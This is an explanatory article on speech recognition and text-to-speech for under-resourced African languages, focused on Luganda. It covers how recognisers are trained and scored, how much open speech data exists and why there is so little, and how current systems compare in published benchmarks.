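# Speech technology and under-resourced African languages: who is understood, who is not, and what open data can change

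## What does a machine need before it can understand a spoken language?

Speech technology covers two kinds of software. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and text-to-speech (TTS) reads text aloud in a synthetic voice. Dictation, captions and voice-operated phone services depend on one or both. ASR produces only a transcript. Any program that then answers a question or flags a topic works from that transcript, including any errors in it.

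Both kinds of software learn from examples, so their quality in a given language depends on the recordings and texts developers can get. Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Most are under-resourced, meaning they have too little usable digital speech and text to build reliable tools, however many people speak them. Luganda, spoken in Uganda, is one of the better-documented cases.

### Luganda

Luganda is the language of the Baganda, whose home region, Buganda, includes much of central Uganda and the capital, Kampala. People also use it as a common language in towns well outside Buganda, and *Luganda Text-to-Speech Machine* (Nandutu and Mwebaze, 2020) calls it the country's most spoken native language. *Building Text and Speech Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Nakatumba-Nabende, Babirye and colleagues, 2024) counts over 41 indigenous languages in Uganda. The main official languages, English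 and Swahili, are not among them.

The number of Luganda speakers depends on who is counted. About 5.6 million people speak it as a first language and some 5.4 million more as a second, about 11 million in total. Nakatumba-Nabende's team at Makerere University in Kampala gives 7 million. *The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus* (Mukiibi, Katumba and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same university, gives more than 15 million. Neither paper separates first-language from second-language speakers, and including both groups still doesn't explain the higher figure.

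Two features of Luganda matter for machines. First, like other Bantu languages, it sorts its nouns into classes and marks the class with a prefix, as in *omuntu* ("person") and *abantu* ("people"). Verbs take a matching prefix, so *abantu balina* ("people have") marks the plural twice. Second, a single word can take several prefixes and suffixes, so the one word *okwegendereza* means "to be careful".

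Luganda is also tonal. *Kabaka* means "king" when all three syllables have the same pitch and "the little one catches" when the first is higher. Ordinary spelling doesn't mark tone, so a recogniser can write the word correctly without distinguishing the two meanings, but a speech synthesiser has to work out the right pitch.

### Learning from transcribed speech

The basic material for ASR is transcribed speech, meaning recordings paired with a written version of what the speaker said. Mukiibi and colleagues describe the steps in a Luganda recogniser they built to monitor radio. Software cuts each recording into short slices and reduces each slice to a list of numbers describing its mix of frequencies. A neural network (in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers) takes in each slice along with the nine on either side and outputs, for that slice, a probability for every possible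 character: the letters a to z, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank".

Nobody has to mark which slice goes with which letter. A method called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, considers every way of stretching the correct transcript across the slices. To turn a string of slice-by-slice characters back into text, it merges repeats and then deletes blanks. The string "e e t – t a a k a", where the dash is a blank, collapses to *ettaka*, "land". Without the blank the two t's would merge into one, and Luganda is full of doubled consonants. The probability of a transcript *y*, given a recording *x*, is then

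P(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>π</sub> Π<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>t</sub>)

Here π runs over all the strings that collapse to *y*, and p<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>t</sub>) is the network's probability for that string's character at slice *t*. Training adjusts the network's numbers over many thousands of clips to raise this probability for the correct transcripts. The transcripts therefore have to follow the sound closely. Mukiibi's transcribers wrote out numbers, dates and titles in full, as the speaker said them.

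### Counting the errors

The usual yardstick for a finished recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the machine's output with a human transcript and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It divides the sum by N, the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation in characters. Lower is better for both.

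One of the Makerere radio clips contains the words *abantu balina okwegendereza ekifuba*, roughly "people must be careful of the cough". The recogniser wrote *ekifo*, "place", instead of *ekifuba*. If the other three words are counted as correct, there is one substitution in four words, a WER of 25%. Changing *ekifuba* to *ekifo* takes three character edits: replacing the u with o and deleting the b and the a. The phrase has 35 characters including spaces, so the CER is 3/35, or about 9%. Neither percentage takes into account that the wrong word was the most important one in the sentence.

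WER can exceed 100% because inserted words increase the numerator but not the denominator. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of recognisers on 19 African languages, reports a WER of 117% on Amharic for Whisper-Large-v3, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser. In one clip of Soga, a close relative of Luganda, a smaller Whisper model transcribed the opening correctly and then produced the word "emiti" more than 100 times.

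The gap between 25% and 9% in the cough example points to a bias in WER. The English version of the sentence has seven words, so the same slip would cost 14%. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) avoids WER altogether for this reason, citing a single word of Tatar, a Turkic language, that takes seven words to translate. Long words are also simply easier to get wrong. Suppose each character has an independent 8% chance of error. A four-letter word then contains a mistake 28% of the time, and an eight-letter word 49% of the time. (Real errors cluster, so the true penalty is milder.)

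*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this pattern. With 100 hours of training speech in each language, one type of recogniser had a WER of 41.8% on Luganda and 30.3% on Akan, a Ghanaian language. Its CER was 7.9% on Luganda and 9.7% on Akan, so the two measures rank the systems in opposite orders. The recordings differed in style as well as language, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to language alone.

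CER matches human judgement slightly better than WER, according to *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024). Twenty people per language rated machine transcripts in English, Malayalam and Arabic. In all three languages, CER ranked the transcripts more like the raters did, by about five percentage points of correlation. The paper also gives examples of spelling variation. Writing one Māori word as two, which changes nothing in the speech, produces a WER of 40% but a CER of 4%.

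CER has limits too. In the Ge'ez script used for Amharic, each character stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so one wrong vowel in a short word counts as a whole wrong character. Olufemi and colleagues warn against comparing error rates across scripts. Tone also complicates scoring where the spelling marks it. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026), the best system tested on Yoruba, spoken in Nigeria, got 37% of the tones wrong. Its WER was 79% and its CER 31%, but when the team scored individual features of each sound, such as whether a vowel is nasal, the error rate was 15%. The system had learned far more Yoruba than its WER suggests, even if a reader would struggle with its transcripts.

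WER is still the most common measure. Imam, Belay and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 71 studies and found that few used any other.

### What untranscribed audio adds

Transcription is slow, skilled work, while audio without transcripts is much easier to find. A network can learn from this audio alone by filling in gaps. In one widely used method, which Chen and colleagues describe, software first sorts snippets of sound into clusters by similarity. It then hides parts of a recording and trains the network to predict which cluster belongs in each gap. To do this well, the network must learn regularities in speech, such as which sounds differ and which tend to follow one another.

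A pretrained model has already learned from a large amount of speech, usually in many languages. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on transcribed speech from the language they care about, so that it connects sounds to letters. It cannot learn this connection from audio alone. Imam and colleagues mention a huge collection of Kinyarwanda recordings from YouTube that developers have largely left unused because they lack transcripts.

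Work by Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues suggests how much pretraining can help. They fine-tuned XLS-R, a model pretrained on 436,000 hours of untranscribed speech in 128 languages, on 113 hours of transcribed Luganda. It reached a WER of 12% and a CER of 3%, compared with 23% and 9% for a system that started from an English recogniser. The two systems also differ in design, so the untranscribed audio may not account for the whole difference. The comparison may also favour XLS-R because its pretraining included Luganda clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of donated voices, which also supplied the test clips. Nahabwe and colleagues dropped Kinyarwanda from their XLS-R tests because of this kind of overlap.

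Pretraining does not remove the need for transcripts. Chen's team also tried about eight hours of recordings in Uneme, an endangered Nigerian language that was not in the pretraining audio. Their best model had a CER of 46% on natural speech and a WER of 99.7%, so it had learned a good deal about the sounds but could spell almost no words.

Pretraining can also use transcribed speech from other languages. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of it. Mukiibi's team fine-tuned an English recogniser on Kinyarwanda and then on Luganda, reasoning that the two Bantu languages share much of their structure (*omuntu* in Luganda is *umuntu* in Kinyarwanda). They published no results without the Kinyarwanda step, so the benefit of that step is unknown.

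### Why written text is needed as well

Much transcribed speech begins as text that somebody has to supply. On Common Voice, for example, volunteers read sentences from a screen and check each other's recordings. Nakatumba-Nabende's team collected sentences from contributors, some of whom had no way to type and wrote on paper for the team to type up. The team capped sentences at 14 words, excluded digits, abbreviations and hard words, and required each sentence to stay in one language apart from a few borrowed terms. Rules like these make sentences easy to read aloud, but they also keep code-switching out of the training data, even though many East Africans move between languages as they talk.

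Text has a second use, in choosing between transcripts that sound alike. A language model, in its simplest form, counts word sequences in a large body of text and estimates how likely each word is after the few before it. The recogniser then looks for the transcript with the best combined score:

score(*y*) = log P(*y* | *x*) + α log P<sub>LM</sub>(*y*)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, the second measures how plausible the word sequence is, and α sets the balance between them. Mukiibi's team built their language model from 500,000 Luganda sentences, taken from news sites, authors' documents and the Bible.

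In Nahabwe's tests, adding a language model to XLS-R after 100 hours of fine-tuning cut WER for Luganda from 42.9% to 20.7%. CER was only 8.4% before the addition, which suggests that many of the wrong words had small spelling errors that the language model could correct. But for Bemba, a Zambian language, adding a language model raised WER from 42.5% to 58.5%. The Bemba recordings were conversations, and Nahabwe and colleagues suspect that the language model's training text did not resemble them, in which case the model would replace correct words with ones more likely in that text.

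Synthetic voices need text for a third purpose, as scripts. TTS learns from the same kind of pairs as ASR, but with text as the input and sound as the output. A recogniser benefits from recordings with many voices and some background noise. A synthetic voice is easiest to build from recordings of one person reading for hours in a quiet studio, and Luganda has few of these.

Kagumire and Katumba (2024), in *Building a Luganda Text-to-Speech Model From Crowdsourced Data*, worked around the shortage by using recordings from Common Voice. They chose six women with similar intonation by ear, trimmed the silences from the clips and reduced the noise with software. They report better quality than an earlier attempt that mixed more varied voices. In 2020, Nandutu and Mwebaze had built a Luganda voice from locally sourced text and audio. It scored 71% overall in listening tests.

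### Tests on new speech

A zero-shot test runs a pretrained model on a dataset without first fine-tuning it on that dataset. The language may still have been in the model's pretraining data. Omnilingual ASR, one of the systems in the WaxalNet comparison, had a zero-shot WER of 31.9% on Luganda, but its pretraining had covered all 19 languages in the test. A smaller version fine-tuned on Luganda had a WER of 11.2%. Results are worse when the language is new to the model. Whisper does not support Luganda, and a small Whisper model fine-tuned on the other 18 languages had a WER of 84% on it.

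Read speech, in which people read sentences aloud from a screen, is also usually easier to recognise than spontaneous speech, which is unscripted and includes hesitations, restarts and half-finished words. Read speech makes up most of the speech in African datasets. Mukiibi's recogniser had a WER of 33% on read sentences and 47% on radio, which also has background noise and phone-line audio.

A model that copes with spontaneous speech can still do badly on other kinds of speech. The 11.2% error rate for Luganda was measured on people describing pictures in their own words. On a set of read sentences, the same fine-tuned model had an error rate of 51.3%. Those sentences were hard for every system in the comparison, and none got below 41%. But this model had scored 43.7% on them before the fine-tuning, so training on spontaneous Luganda made it about eight points worse at read Luganda.

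Chen's team saw something similar with Uneme when they had a speaker repeat recorded phrases slowly and clearly, word by word. Their best model's CER rose from 46% to 84% on these careful recordings. The team attributed the increase to the mismatch with the natural speech used in training, but the careful recordings also came from a different speaker, which may account for part of it.

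## How much open speech data exists for African languages, and why so little?

Two surveys from 2025 tried to count the speech data that exists for African languages. *Voice of a Continent* (Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found 8,605 hours in 61 languages. Imam and colleagues (2025) found 74 datasets covering 111 languages. By either count, more than nine in ten African languages have no speech data.

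The two teams counted different things. Elmadany's team gathered publicly available recordings, while Imam's team listed datasets described in research papers, including some with restrictive licences and many with no stated licence. This difference greatly affects the picture for Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. In Imam's list, Amharic ranks second only to Kinyarwanda and appears in about 15 datasets, one of them over 1,700 hours long, but Elmadany's team classes it as under-represented.

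Imam and colleagues give two totals for speech data, 11,206 hours in their summary and 33,197 in the body of the paper. The difference almost exactly matches the 22,000 hours of untranscribed Kinyarwanda audio from YouTube. Even the lower figure is approximate. Seventeen of the 74 datasets have no stated length, at least one pools recordings from earlier corpora, and 11 consist of English spoken with African accents. The appendix also mislabels the Luganda Makerere radio corpus as Lingala. Of the datasets with a stated length, 17 have more than 100 hours and 18 have fewer than 10.

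Transcripts exist for 6,109 of Elmadany's 8,605 hours, covering 42 languages. Three collections supply 92% of the transcribed hours: NCHLT (South Africa's official languages), NaijaVoices (Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba) and the African part of Common Voice. Another 334 hours, in 11 languages, are suitable for building synthetic voices. Most of the 61 languages have less than an hour of audio of any kind. A single English corpus, LibriHeavy, has 55,000 transcribed hours, about nine times the transcribed total for all the African languages.

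### The main collections

The 2025 figures are already out of date. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus that Google and five African partners built, with about 14,100 hours in 19 languages for speech recognition and a smaller set of studio recordings for synthetic voices. African Next Voices, a project in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, has recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages. Mozilla's Common Voice had reached 38,932 hours in 289 languages worldwide by December 2025 (Mozilla, *Release live*, 2025). Version 26.0, announced in June 2026, has 598 more hours than the version before and a first set of read sentences in Oromo, an Ethiopian language (Mozilla, *Release live*, 2026).

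| Corpus | African languages | Hours | Transcribed | Type of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 24.0 | 80+ (of 289) | 38,932 in all languages | All; listeners have approved 66% | Read |
| FLEURS | About 20 (of 102) | About 12 per language | All | Read |
| NCHLT | 11, counting South African English | 1,922 | All | Read |
| NaijaVoices | 3 | 1,868 | All | Read |
| MMS-Lab | 300+ (of 1,107) | About 45,000 in all languages | All | Religious texts, read |
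| African Next Voices | 18 | About 9,000 | Unclear | Spontaneous and read |
| WAXAL, for recognition | 19 | About 14,100 | 17% (2,340 hours) | Spontaneous descriptions of pictures |
| WAXAL, for synthetic voices | 15 sets | 247 | All | Read, in a studio |
| Makerere radio | 1 (Luganda) | 155 | 13% (20 hours) | Radio |

MMS-Lab covers the most languages because Meta built it from readings of religious texts, which exist in far more languages than news or fiction. Meta released the models it trained on these readings but not the recordings, so other developers can't train on them. Diack and colleagues put MMS-Lab at more than 500,000 hours, but that figure appears to cover all the audio Meta used to pretrain its models. The transcribed readings are less than a tenth of it. FLEURS is small because its makers meant it mainly for comparing systems.

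Dozens of smaller corpora fill some of the gaps. Elmadany and colleagues list 114 hours of speech about farming in three Senegalese languages, 150 hours about money in four languages, and 54 transcribed hours from a project in Zambia. Small collections tend to have few speakers and topics. Imam's team judged 47 of the 74 datasets it assessed to be at high risk of bias, most often because of their size.

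Luganda has a lot of open speech data by these standards. It is included in Common Voice, WAXAL, the Makerere radio corpus and Sunbird AI's *Sunbird African Language Technology (SALT) dataset*. SALT consists of 25,000 sentences in English and six languages of Uganda and East Africa. About 5,000 of the sentences have recordings, some by ordinary speakers in everyday settings and some by professionals in a studio.

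### Hours per million speakers

Dividing the hours recorded in a language by its number of speakers shows roughly how evenly the recording effort has been spread. Common Voice is convenient for this because it collects every language in the same way. The hours below come from the datasheets in Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (March 2026), except for Luganda. Its figure is the 300 hours that Mukiibi and colleagues reported in 2022, so it is best read as a minimum.

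| Language | Hours recorded | Speakers (millions) | Hours per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 2,384 | 14 | 170 |
| Luganda | 300 | 11 | 27 |
| Swahili | 1,064 | 80–200 | 5–13 |
| English | 3,766 | 1,500 | 2.5 |
| Siswati | 0.22 | 4.7 | 0.05 |

The speaker counts are rounded and include second-language speakers. The count for Kinyarwanda is roughly the population of Rwanda and leaves out speakers in neighbouring countries. The count for Siswati, a language of Eswatini and South Africa also known as Swati, comes from Elmadany and colleagues. Estimates for Swahili vary too widely to give a single figure. Luganda would have 54 hours per million speakers if only first-language speakers were counted, and 20 with the 15 million speakers that Mukiibi and colleagues assume.

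English comes fourth. Mozilla reports that nearly 100,000 people recorded English sentences, but they averaged just over two minutes each. The Kinyarwanda recordings come from 1,181 people who gave about two hours each. A campaign with about a thousand committed participants was enough to put Kinyarwanda far ahead of languages with many times more speakers, but a model trained on the recordings learns from relatively few voices.

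English also has large open corpora outside Common Voice. LibriHeavy alone adds about 37 hours per million speakers, which takes English past Luganda. Common Voice can also understate how much data exists for African languages. Its Siswati dataset holds 111 clips from two people, but Elmadany and colleagues found 307 hours of Siswati across all public sources, or 65 hours per million speakers. The Amharic dataset in version 24.0 was only 58 megabytes, according to Mozilla Data Collective, which is less than two and a half hours at the compression rate of the Kinyarwanda files.

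Nigerian Pidgin has the widest gap between speakers and audio in Elmadany's survey, with about 120 million speakers and 0.21 hours of audio, or about six seconds per million speakers. Imam's review lists a 6.8-hour Pidgin dataset, which would raise that to about three and a half minutes per million. Oromo, with 45 million speakers, had 34 hours, or 45 minutes per million. WAXAL has since added at least 30 transcribed hours of Oromo.

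The number of hours of speech per million speakers measures effort, but it is a poor guide to how well a recogniser will work, because a model needs much the same amount of Siswati whether five million people speak it or fifty million. Training depends on the total number of hours, and even Kinyarwanda has far fewer than English.

### Why there is so little

The number of speakers doesn't explain the shortage. South Ndebele, a South African language with 2.4 million speakers, has 223 hours of public audio, more than six times as much as Elmadany's team found for Oromo, which has more speakers. People who work on African speech offer several other explanations, including a lack of written text. The evidence is strongest for copyright and the labour of transcription, and suggestive for language policy. Most of the other explanations are assertions, though some are quite plausible.

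#### Too little text

Many African languages have little writing online, so sentences for volunteers to read aloud are hard to find. In the Common Voice datasheets, the Kinyarwanda collection has 1.4 million sentences and 1.7 million clips, so volunteers have read each sentence little more than once on average. Without so much text, they would have had to read the same sentences repeatedly, and the recordings would contain far fewer different words.

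The immediate obstacle for Siswati was a lack of readers, not text. Mozilla lists 8,410 sentences ready for recording, which would make about 17 hours of speech if each were read once at seven seconds a clip, but almost nobody recorded them. Mozilla's *Creating Community Driven Datasets* (2023), a report on the Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Luganda campaigns, gives one likely reason: the work is repetitive, and its benefits to the community are indirect and uncertain.

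People can record spontaneous speech without any written text. The WAXAL speakers, for example, described pictures instead of reading a script. A shortage of text therefore explains part of the gap in read speech and makes language models harder to build, but it can't explain the lack of recorded conversation.

#### Schools and governments that use English or French

Parliaments, courts and school systems routinely produce transcripts, textbooks and recordings in the languages they work in. Much of Africa's official business takes place in English, French or Portuguese, so this material adds to the data for languages that already have plenty. Elmadany and colleagues attribute the uneven distribution of data largely to language policy, along with media use, archiving and targeted collection projects.

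South Africa offers the strongest evidence for this view. NCHLT covers all 11 languages that were official when the project began, and the smaller ones have a lot of data for their number of speakers. South Ndebele has about 93 hours per million speakers, more than 120 times the rate for Oromo. But Oromo is the working language of Ethiopia's largest region, and schools there teach in it. Luganda has no comparable national status, yet it has far more data per speaker than Oromo.

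Official status seems to help a language mainly when someone pays for recordings. Elmadany's team counted hours of speech and found that most of the hours in the well-supplied languages come from one or two big projects, such as Common Voice for Kinyarwanda and NaijaVoices for Igbo. The link between those projects and language policy is an interpretation, since the survey doesn't compare otherwise similar languages under different policies.

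#### Weak commercial demand

Imam and colleagues reported in 2025 that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant recognised no African languages. Companies may see little profit in languages whose speakers have low incomes, or they may want to offer these languages but lack the data. The finding fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart would require knowing what companies spend on data, or comparing languages with similar numbers of speakers but different incomes, and neither survey does this.

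Demand also doesn't guarantee open data. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *MATERIAL Swahili-English Language Pack* (2026) contains about 112 hours of Swahili telephone conversations with transcripts and English translations. The company Appen produced it for a US intelligence research programme on searching foreign-language material with English queries. The consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, normally charges for its corpora, so a small developer in Dar es Salaam may be unable to afford this one.

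Much open English speech data has little to do with commercial demand. LibriSpeech, a standard English corpus of 1,000 hours, consists of public-domain audiobooks. Volunteers read the books aloud for listeners, and researchers later matched the recordings to the printed text. Few African languages have a comparable stock of free books with free recordings, and the closest equivalent in many of them is a recorded Bible.

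#### Unsettled spelling

If two transcribers spell the same word differently, a recogniser learns from conflicting examples. Imam and colleagues name inconsistent spelling as a serious obstacle to training and testing, but they don't measure it. It could plausibly affect Nigerian Pidgin, which has no generally accepted spelling.

WAXAL provides some indirect evidence about spelling variation. A second person independently transcribed over 30% of the transcribed clips, and the two versions differed in 4.8% of characters. Some of these differences must come from mishearing and typing mistakes, so spelling accounts for less than 4.8% on average across the 19 languages. One or two languages could still have much more disagreement than the average.

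Luganda has had a standard spelling since 1947. Mukiibi's team checked random samples from each of its transcribers and found errors in 0.3% of words. That check was probably more lenient than WAXAL's double transcription, but nothing in it suggests that spelling delayed the work. Inconsistent spelling lowers the quality of a corpus, but nobody has shown that it stops people from recording one.

#### Missing letters on keyboards

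Luganda uses the letter ŋ for the sound at the end of the English word "sing". Ordinary keyboards don't have it, and many writers type *ng'* instead. Awkward typing may well discourage people from writing in their own language, which would reduce the supply of text, but neither survey measures this.

The Makerere recogniser shows a related problem in software. To keep the English alphabet, the team replaced every ŋ in the Luganda text with plain *ng*, which made the spelling in the corpus less accurate but removed no speech. Luganda also has a separate *ng* sound, as in the English word "finger", so the model could no longer learn to spell the two differently. Since the model could also write apostrophes, *ng'* would have preserved the distinction.

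#### The labour of transcription

The evidence is better here, because teams have repeatedly collected far more audio than they could transcribe. Diack and colleagues paid local experts to transcribe only 10–17% of the WAXAL recordings, leaving about 11,760 hours without text. The Kinyarwanda audio from YouTube is another example.

Radio is especially slow to transcribe, partly because music plays under the speech and people talk over each other. Mukiibi and colleagues used software to pick out the segments most likely to contain speech, wrote detailed rules for difficult cases, and had Luganda linguists transcribe them.

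Read speech avoids most of the transcription work because the text exists before the recording, but checking the recordings still takes time. Volunteers have approved 84% of the Kinyarwanda hours on Common Voice and 73% of the English ones. For Swahili, Mozilla reports that only 392 of 1,064 recorded hours, or 37%, have passed. The rest either failed the check or were still waiting for it, so a headline figure for Swahili can be nearly three times the approved amount.

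Transcribing English takes work too, but English projects have more money and can often start from audio that already has a text, such as an audiobook. The work of transcription also can't explain why most African languages have no recordings to transcribe.

#### Copyright

Copyright restricts both the sentences people can read aloud and the existing recordings they can transcribe. Mozilla's Common Voice accepts only sentences that are in the public domain or whose owner agrees to give up all rights. That rules out most newspapers and modern books unless the publisher agrees. When Luganda joined Common Voice, *Launching Luganda on the Common Voice platform* stated that Uganda's local languages had no open speech datasets and that the few existing resources were under copyright. The page doesn't name these resources, so the claim is hard to check.

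The Makerere radio corpus is much better documented. Mukiibi and colleagues recorded the online streams of more than ten Luganda stations from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. for at least three months. If the recorders ran throughout those hours, they captured over 15,000 hours of radio. The team transcribed 120.7 hours and used them to build its recogniser. It published only 20 of those hours with their transcripts, the part for which it had a station's permission.

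The other 100.7 hours, 83% of the transcribed speech, helped to train Makerere's own model, but other researchers can't download them. Another group that wanted as much transcribed Luganda radio would have to pay linguists to transcribe about a hundred hours again. The paper's acknowledgements list two stations, Radio Simba and Tropical FM, as providers of data. The paper doesn't mention whether the team asked the other stations for permission or whether any refused. The release also includes 135 hours of untranscribed radio, and the paper doesn't explain what permission covered it.

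The published hours also carry a licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions, so a company can't use them in a product, and a researcher who corrects the transcripts can't share the improved set. Common Voice avoids this problem by having contributors release their recordings for any use from the start. But it has to collect new speech, most of it read from a screen, while radio stations broadcast thousands of hours of people talking freely in Luganda every month.

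## How well do today's systems recognise African languages?

As released, the best free recogniser gets about a third of the words wrong in a typical African language, and most of the alternatives get nearly every word wrong. Accuracy also varies greatly with the kind of speech, and a system's published list of languages is a poor guide to how well it recognises them.

### The main systems

Anyone can download OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS and Omnilingual ASR. Gemini is Google's general-purpose model, which takes in speech as well as text and images. Sahara is a commercial recogniser from Intron, a company that specialises in African speech.

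| System | Languages listed | African languages among them |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 98 | 10, counting Arabic and Afrikaans |
| MMS | 1,100+ | 300+ |
| Omnilingual ASR | 1,600+ | Several hundred |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 99 | 14, counting Arabic and Afrikaans |
| Sahara v2.5 | 31, plus English and French | 31 |

Whisper's latest version was trained on about five million hours of web audio, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), up from 680,000 hours for the first. MMS has a small add-on for each language, called an adapter, so the user has to choose the language first. Omnilingual comes in two forms, both available in sizes from 300 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The CTC form outputs characters for all the slices of sound at once, as the Makerere recogniser does. The LLM form uses a language model to generate the transcript piece by piece, with each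 piece depending on the ones before it, which is slower but usually more accurate.

MMS, Omnilingual and Sahara list Luganda. Whisper and Gemini 3.8 Live don't.

### Fifty-two models on the same recordings

The broadest comparison comes from Microsoft Research Africa in Nairobi. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, ran 52 downloadable models on 199,438 clips in 39 African languages, taken from six public corpora. They ignored punctuation and capital letters when scoring. For each model they reported the median across languages, so half the languages did better than the figure and half did worse. These are some of the results:

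| Model | Median WER | Median CER |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual LLM, 7 billion | 34% | 9% |
| Omnilingual CTC, 7 billion | 39% | 11% |
| Omnilingual CTC, 300 million | 54% | 16% |
| MMS, all languages | 52% | 16% |
| Phi-4, Paza version | 96% | 46% |
| wav2vec2-base, English only | 108% | 68% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 97% | 74% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 98% | 81% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 130% | 111% |

A variant of the top model had a slightly lower WER of 32% and a CER of 10%. With CERs this low, a reader could often follow the transcripts, but a program searching them for exact words would have more trouble.

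Of the 52 models, 11 have a median word error rate (WER) of 54% or less. All 11 come from Meta, nine of them versions of Omnilingual and two of MMS. The other 41 have a median WER of 96% or more, which is close to total failure.

Much of this gap reflects which languages each model supports. OpenAI lists only nine of the 39 languages in the test as supported by Whisper, so Whisper's median almost certainly falls on a language that OpenAI never said it could recognise. The 98% therefore shows how Whisper performs on an African language picked at random, not on a supported one such as Swahili.

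### Why the medians by language mislead

To compare languages, Muchai and colleagues also took medians over all 52 models. For the 26 Niger-Congo languages, which include Luganda, Yoruba and Zulu, the median WER is 99%. The best model gets about two-thirds of the words right in a typical language in the test, so the 99% median doesn't mean that machines can't recognise these languages at all.

The median describes a model in the middle of the ranking, where the models don't work. Nineteen of the 52 models were trained only on English. The midpoint of the overall ranking by CER falls between wav2vec2-base, one of those 19, and IBM's Granite 8B, which had a WER of 112%.

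The median CER is worse when the English-only models are excluded. Among the remaining 33 models, it is 74%, the score of Whisper-large-v3-turbo. Although these models are labelled "multilingual", some were trained mainly on European languages. Several English-only models had lower CERs than Whisper, which Muchai's team attributes to chance overlap with English words. Another likely reason is that some of these models transcribe sounds roughly letter by letter, which produces many correct letters in a language whose spelling follows its pronunciation, but hardly any correct words.

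This may help to explain why Luganda looks so good in the comparison. Luganda, Lingala and Nyungwe, a language of Mozambique, have the lowest median CERs of the 39 languages, all under 35%. Luganda's regular spelling in Latin letters would help even a model that was not trained on the language.

With Amharic, by contrast, a model that can output only the English alphabet can't produce a single correct Ge'ez character, whatever the audio. The paper treats the high error rates for Arabic and Amharic as a sign that a difficult script can matter more than the amount of training data. The differences between language families shrank only slightly when the team dropped the English-only models. But many of the remaining models hadn't been trained on Amharic either, so the comparison still can't separate the difficulty of a script from a lack of training on it.

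### Reading aloud and talking

About three-quarters of the PazaBench clips are read speech, so the results are probably better than they would be in everyday use. (The paper labels NaijaVoices conversational, but its speakers read sentences.) On WAXAL's spontaneous descriptions of pictures, Olufemi and colleagues measured an average WER of 52% for the 7-billion-parameter LLM version of Omnilingual before fine-tuning.

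*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems and compared read with conversational speech in 14 languages. The read clips come mostly from corpora such as Common Voice, FLEURS and NCHLT. The conversational speech includes about 100 hours from African Next Voices, 70 hours from WAXAL and 10 hours of podcasts, interviews and other public recordings that native speakers transcribed for the study. The figures below are WERs.

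| System | Luganda, read | Luganda, conversation | 14 languages, read | 14 languages, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual CTC, 300 million | 51.4% | 48.3% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Omnilingual CTC, 1 billion | 35.5% | 42.8% | 33.1% | 33.9% |
| Omnilingual CTC, 7 billion | 23.9% | 42.2% | 27.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 31.5% | 36.8% | 32.1% |
| Sahara-v2 | 19.4% | 39.3% | 20.6% | 23.8% |

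Conversation was harder than read speech on average for Sahara and the two larger Omnilingual models, but easier for Gemini and the smallest Omnilingual model. The effect varied widely by language. From read speech to conversation, the largest Omnilingual model's error rate fell from 22% to 10% in Kinyarwanda and from 14% to 8% in Swahili, but rose from 23% to 36% in Yoruba and from 25% to 50% in Hausa. In conversational Hausa it did worse than the two smaller versions, although the paper describes the gains from size as consistent.

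In Luganda, the best system depends on the kind of speech tested. Sahara is well ahead on read sentences, but its error rate doubles in conversation, where Gemini rises from third among the large systems to first. A developer who used read-speech scores to choose a system for a Luganda phone line would have picked the wrong one. Even Gemini gets nearly a third of the words wrong, about the same as the 31.9% that Olufemi's team found for the LLM version of Omnilingual on different Luganda recordings.

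In AfriVox-v2's results table, Gemini had the lowest error rate of all five systems on conversational Amharic, Hausa and Luganda, and its average error rate for conversation matches that of the largest Omnilingual model. These results contradict the claim in the paper's text that Gemini consistently lags behind dedicated speech recognisers.

#### A company testing its own product

All three authors work for Intron, which makes Sahara. They disclose this in a footnote and say that they tested every system under identical conditions. They also published results in which Gemini and Omnilingual beat Sahara on five of the 14 languages in conversational speech.

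Two of the team's choices could still have helped Sahara. To clean the conversational data, the team listened to clips on which its best-performing model had unusually high error rates, and removed bad recordings and mismatched transcripts. About 90% of the clips remained. If that model was Sahara, as its results suggest, the cleaning was more likely to remove clips that raised Sahara's error rate than clips that raised its competitors'. The team also tested only the CTC form of Omnilingual, because it is faster. In PazaBench, the LLM form of the same size had a median WER five points lower. Sahara's average lead in conversation over the largest Omnilingual model is more than eight points, so it might well still lead in a fairer test, but probably by less.

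#### Subjects, numbers and names

Awobade and colleagues also sorted sentences into ten subject areas, from farming and health to telecommunications, and Sahara had the lowest error rate in all ten. It averaged 16% for farming and health and 25% for telecommunications. Gemini did worst on farming, at 37%.

These differences are rough. Gemini 3 assigned the subject labels, and when people checked a sample, only 42% of the labels were right. Some groups are also tiny. The benchmark has 470 sentences about telecommunications across 20 languages, and according to the paper, its scores of 0% for Ga, a Ghanaian language, reflect a shortage of test sentences.

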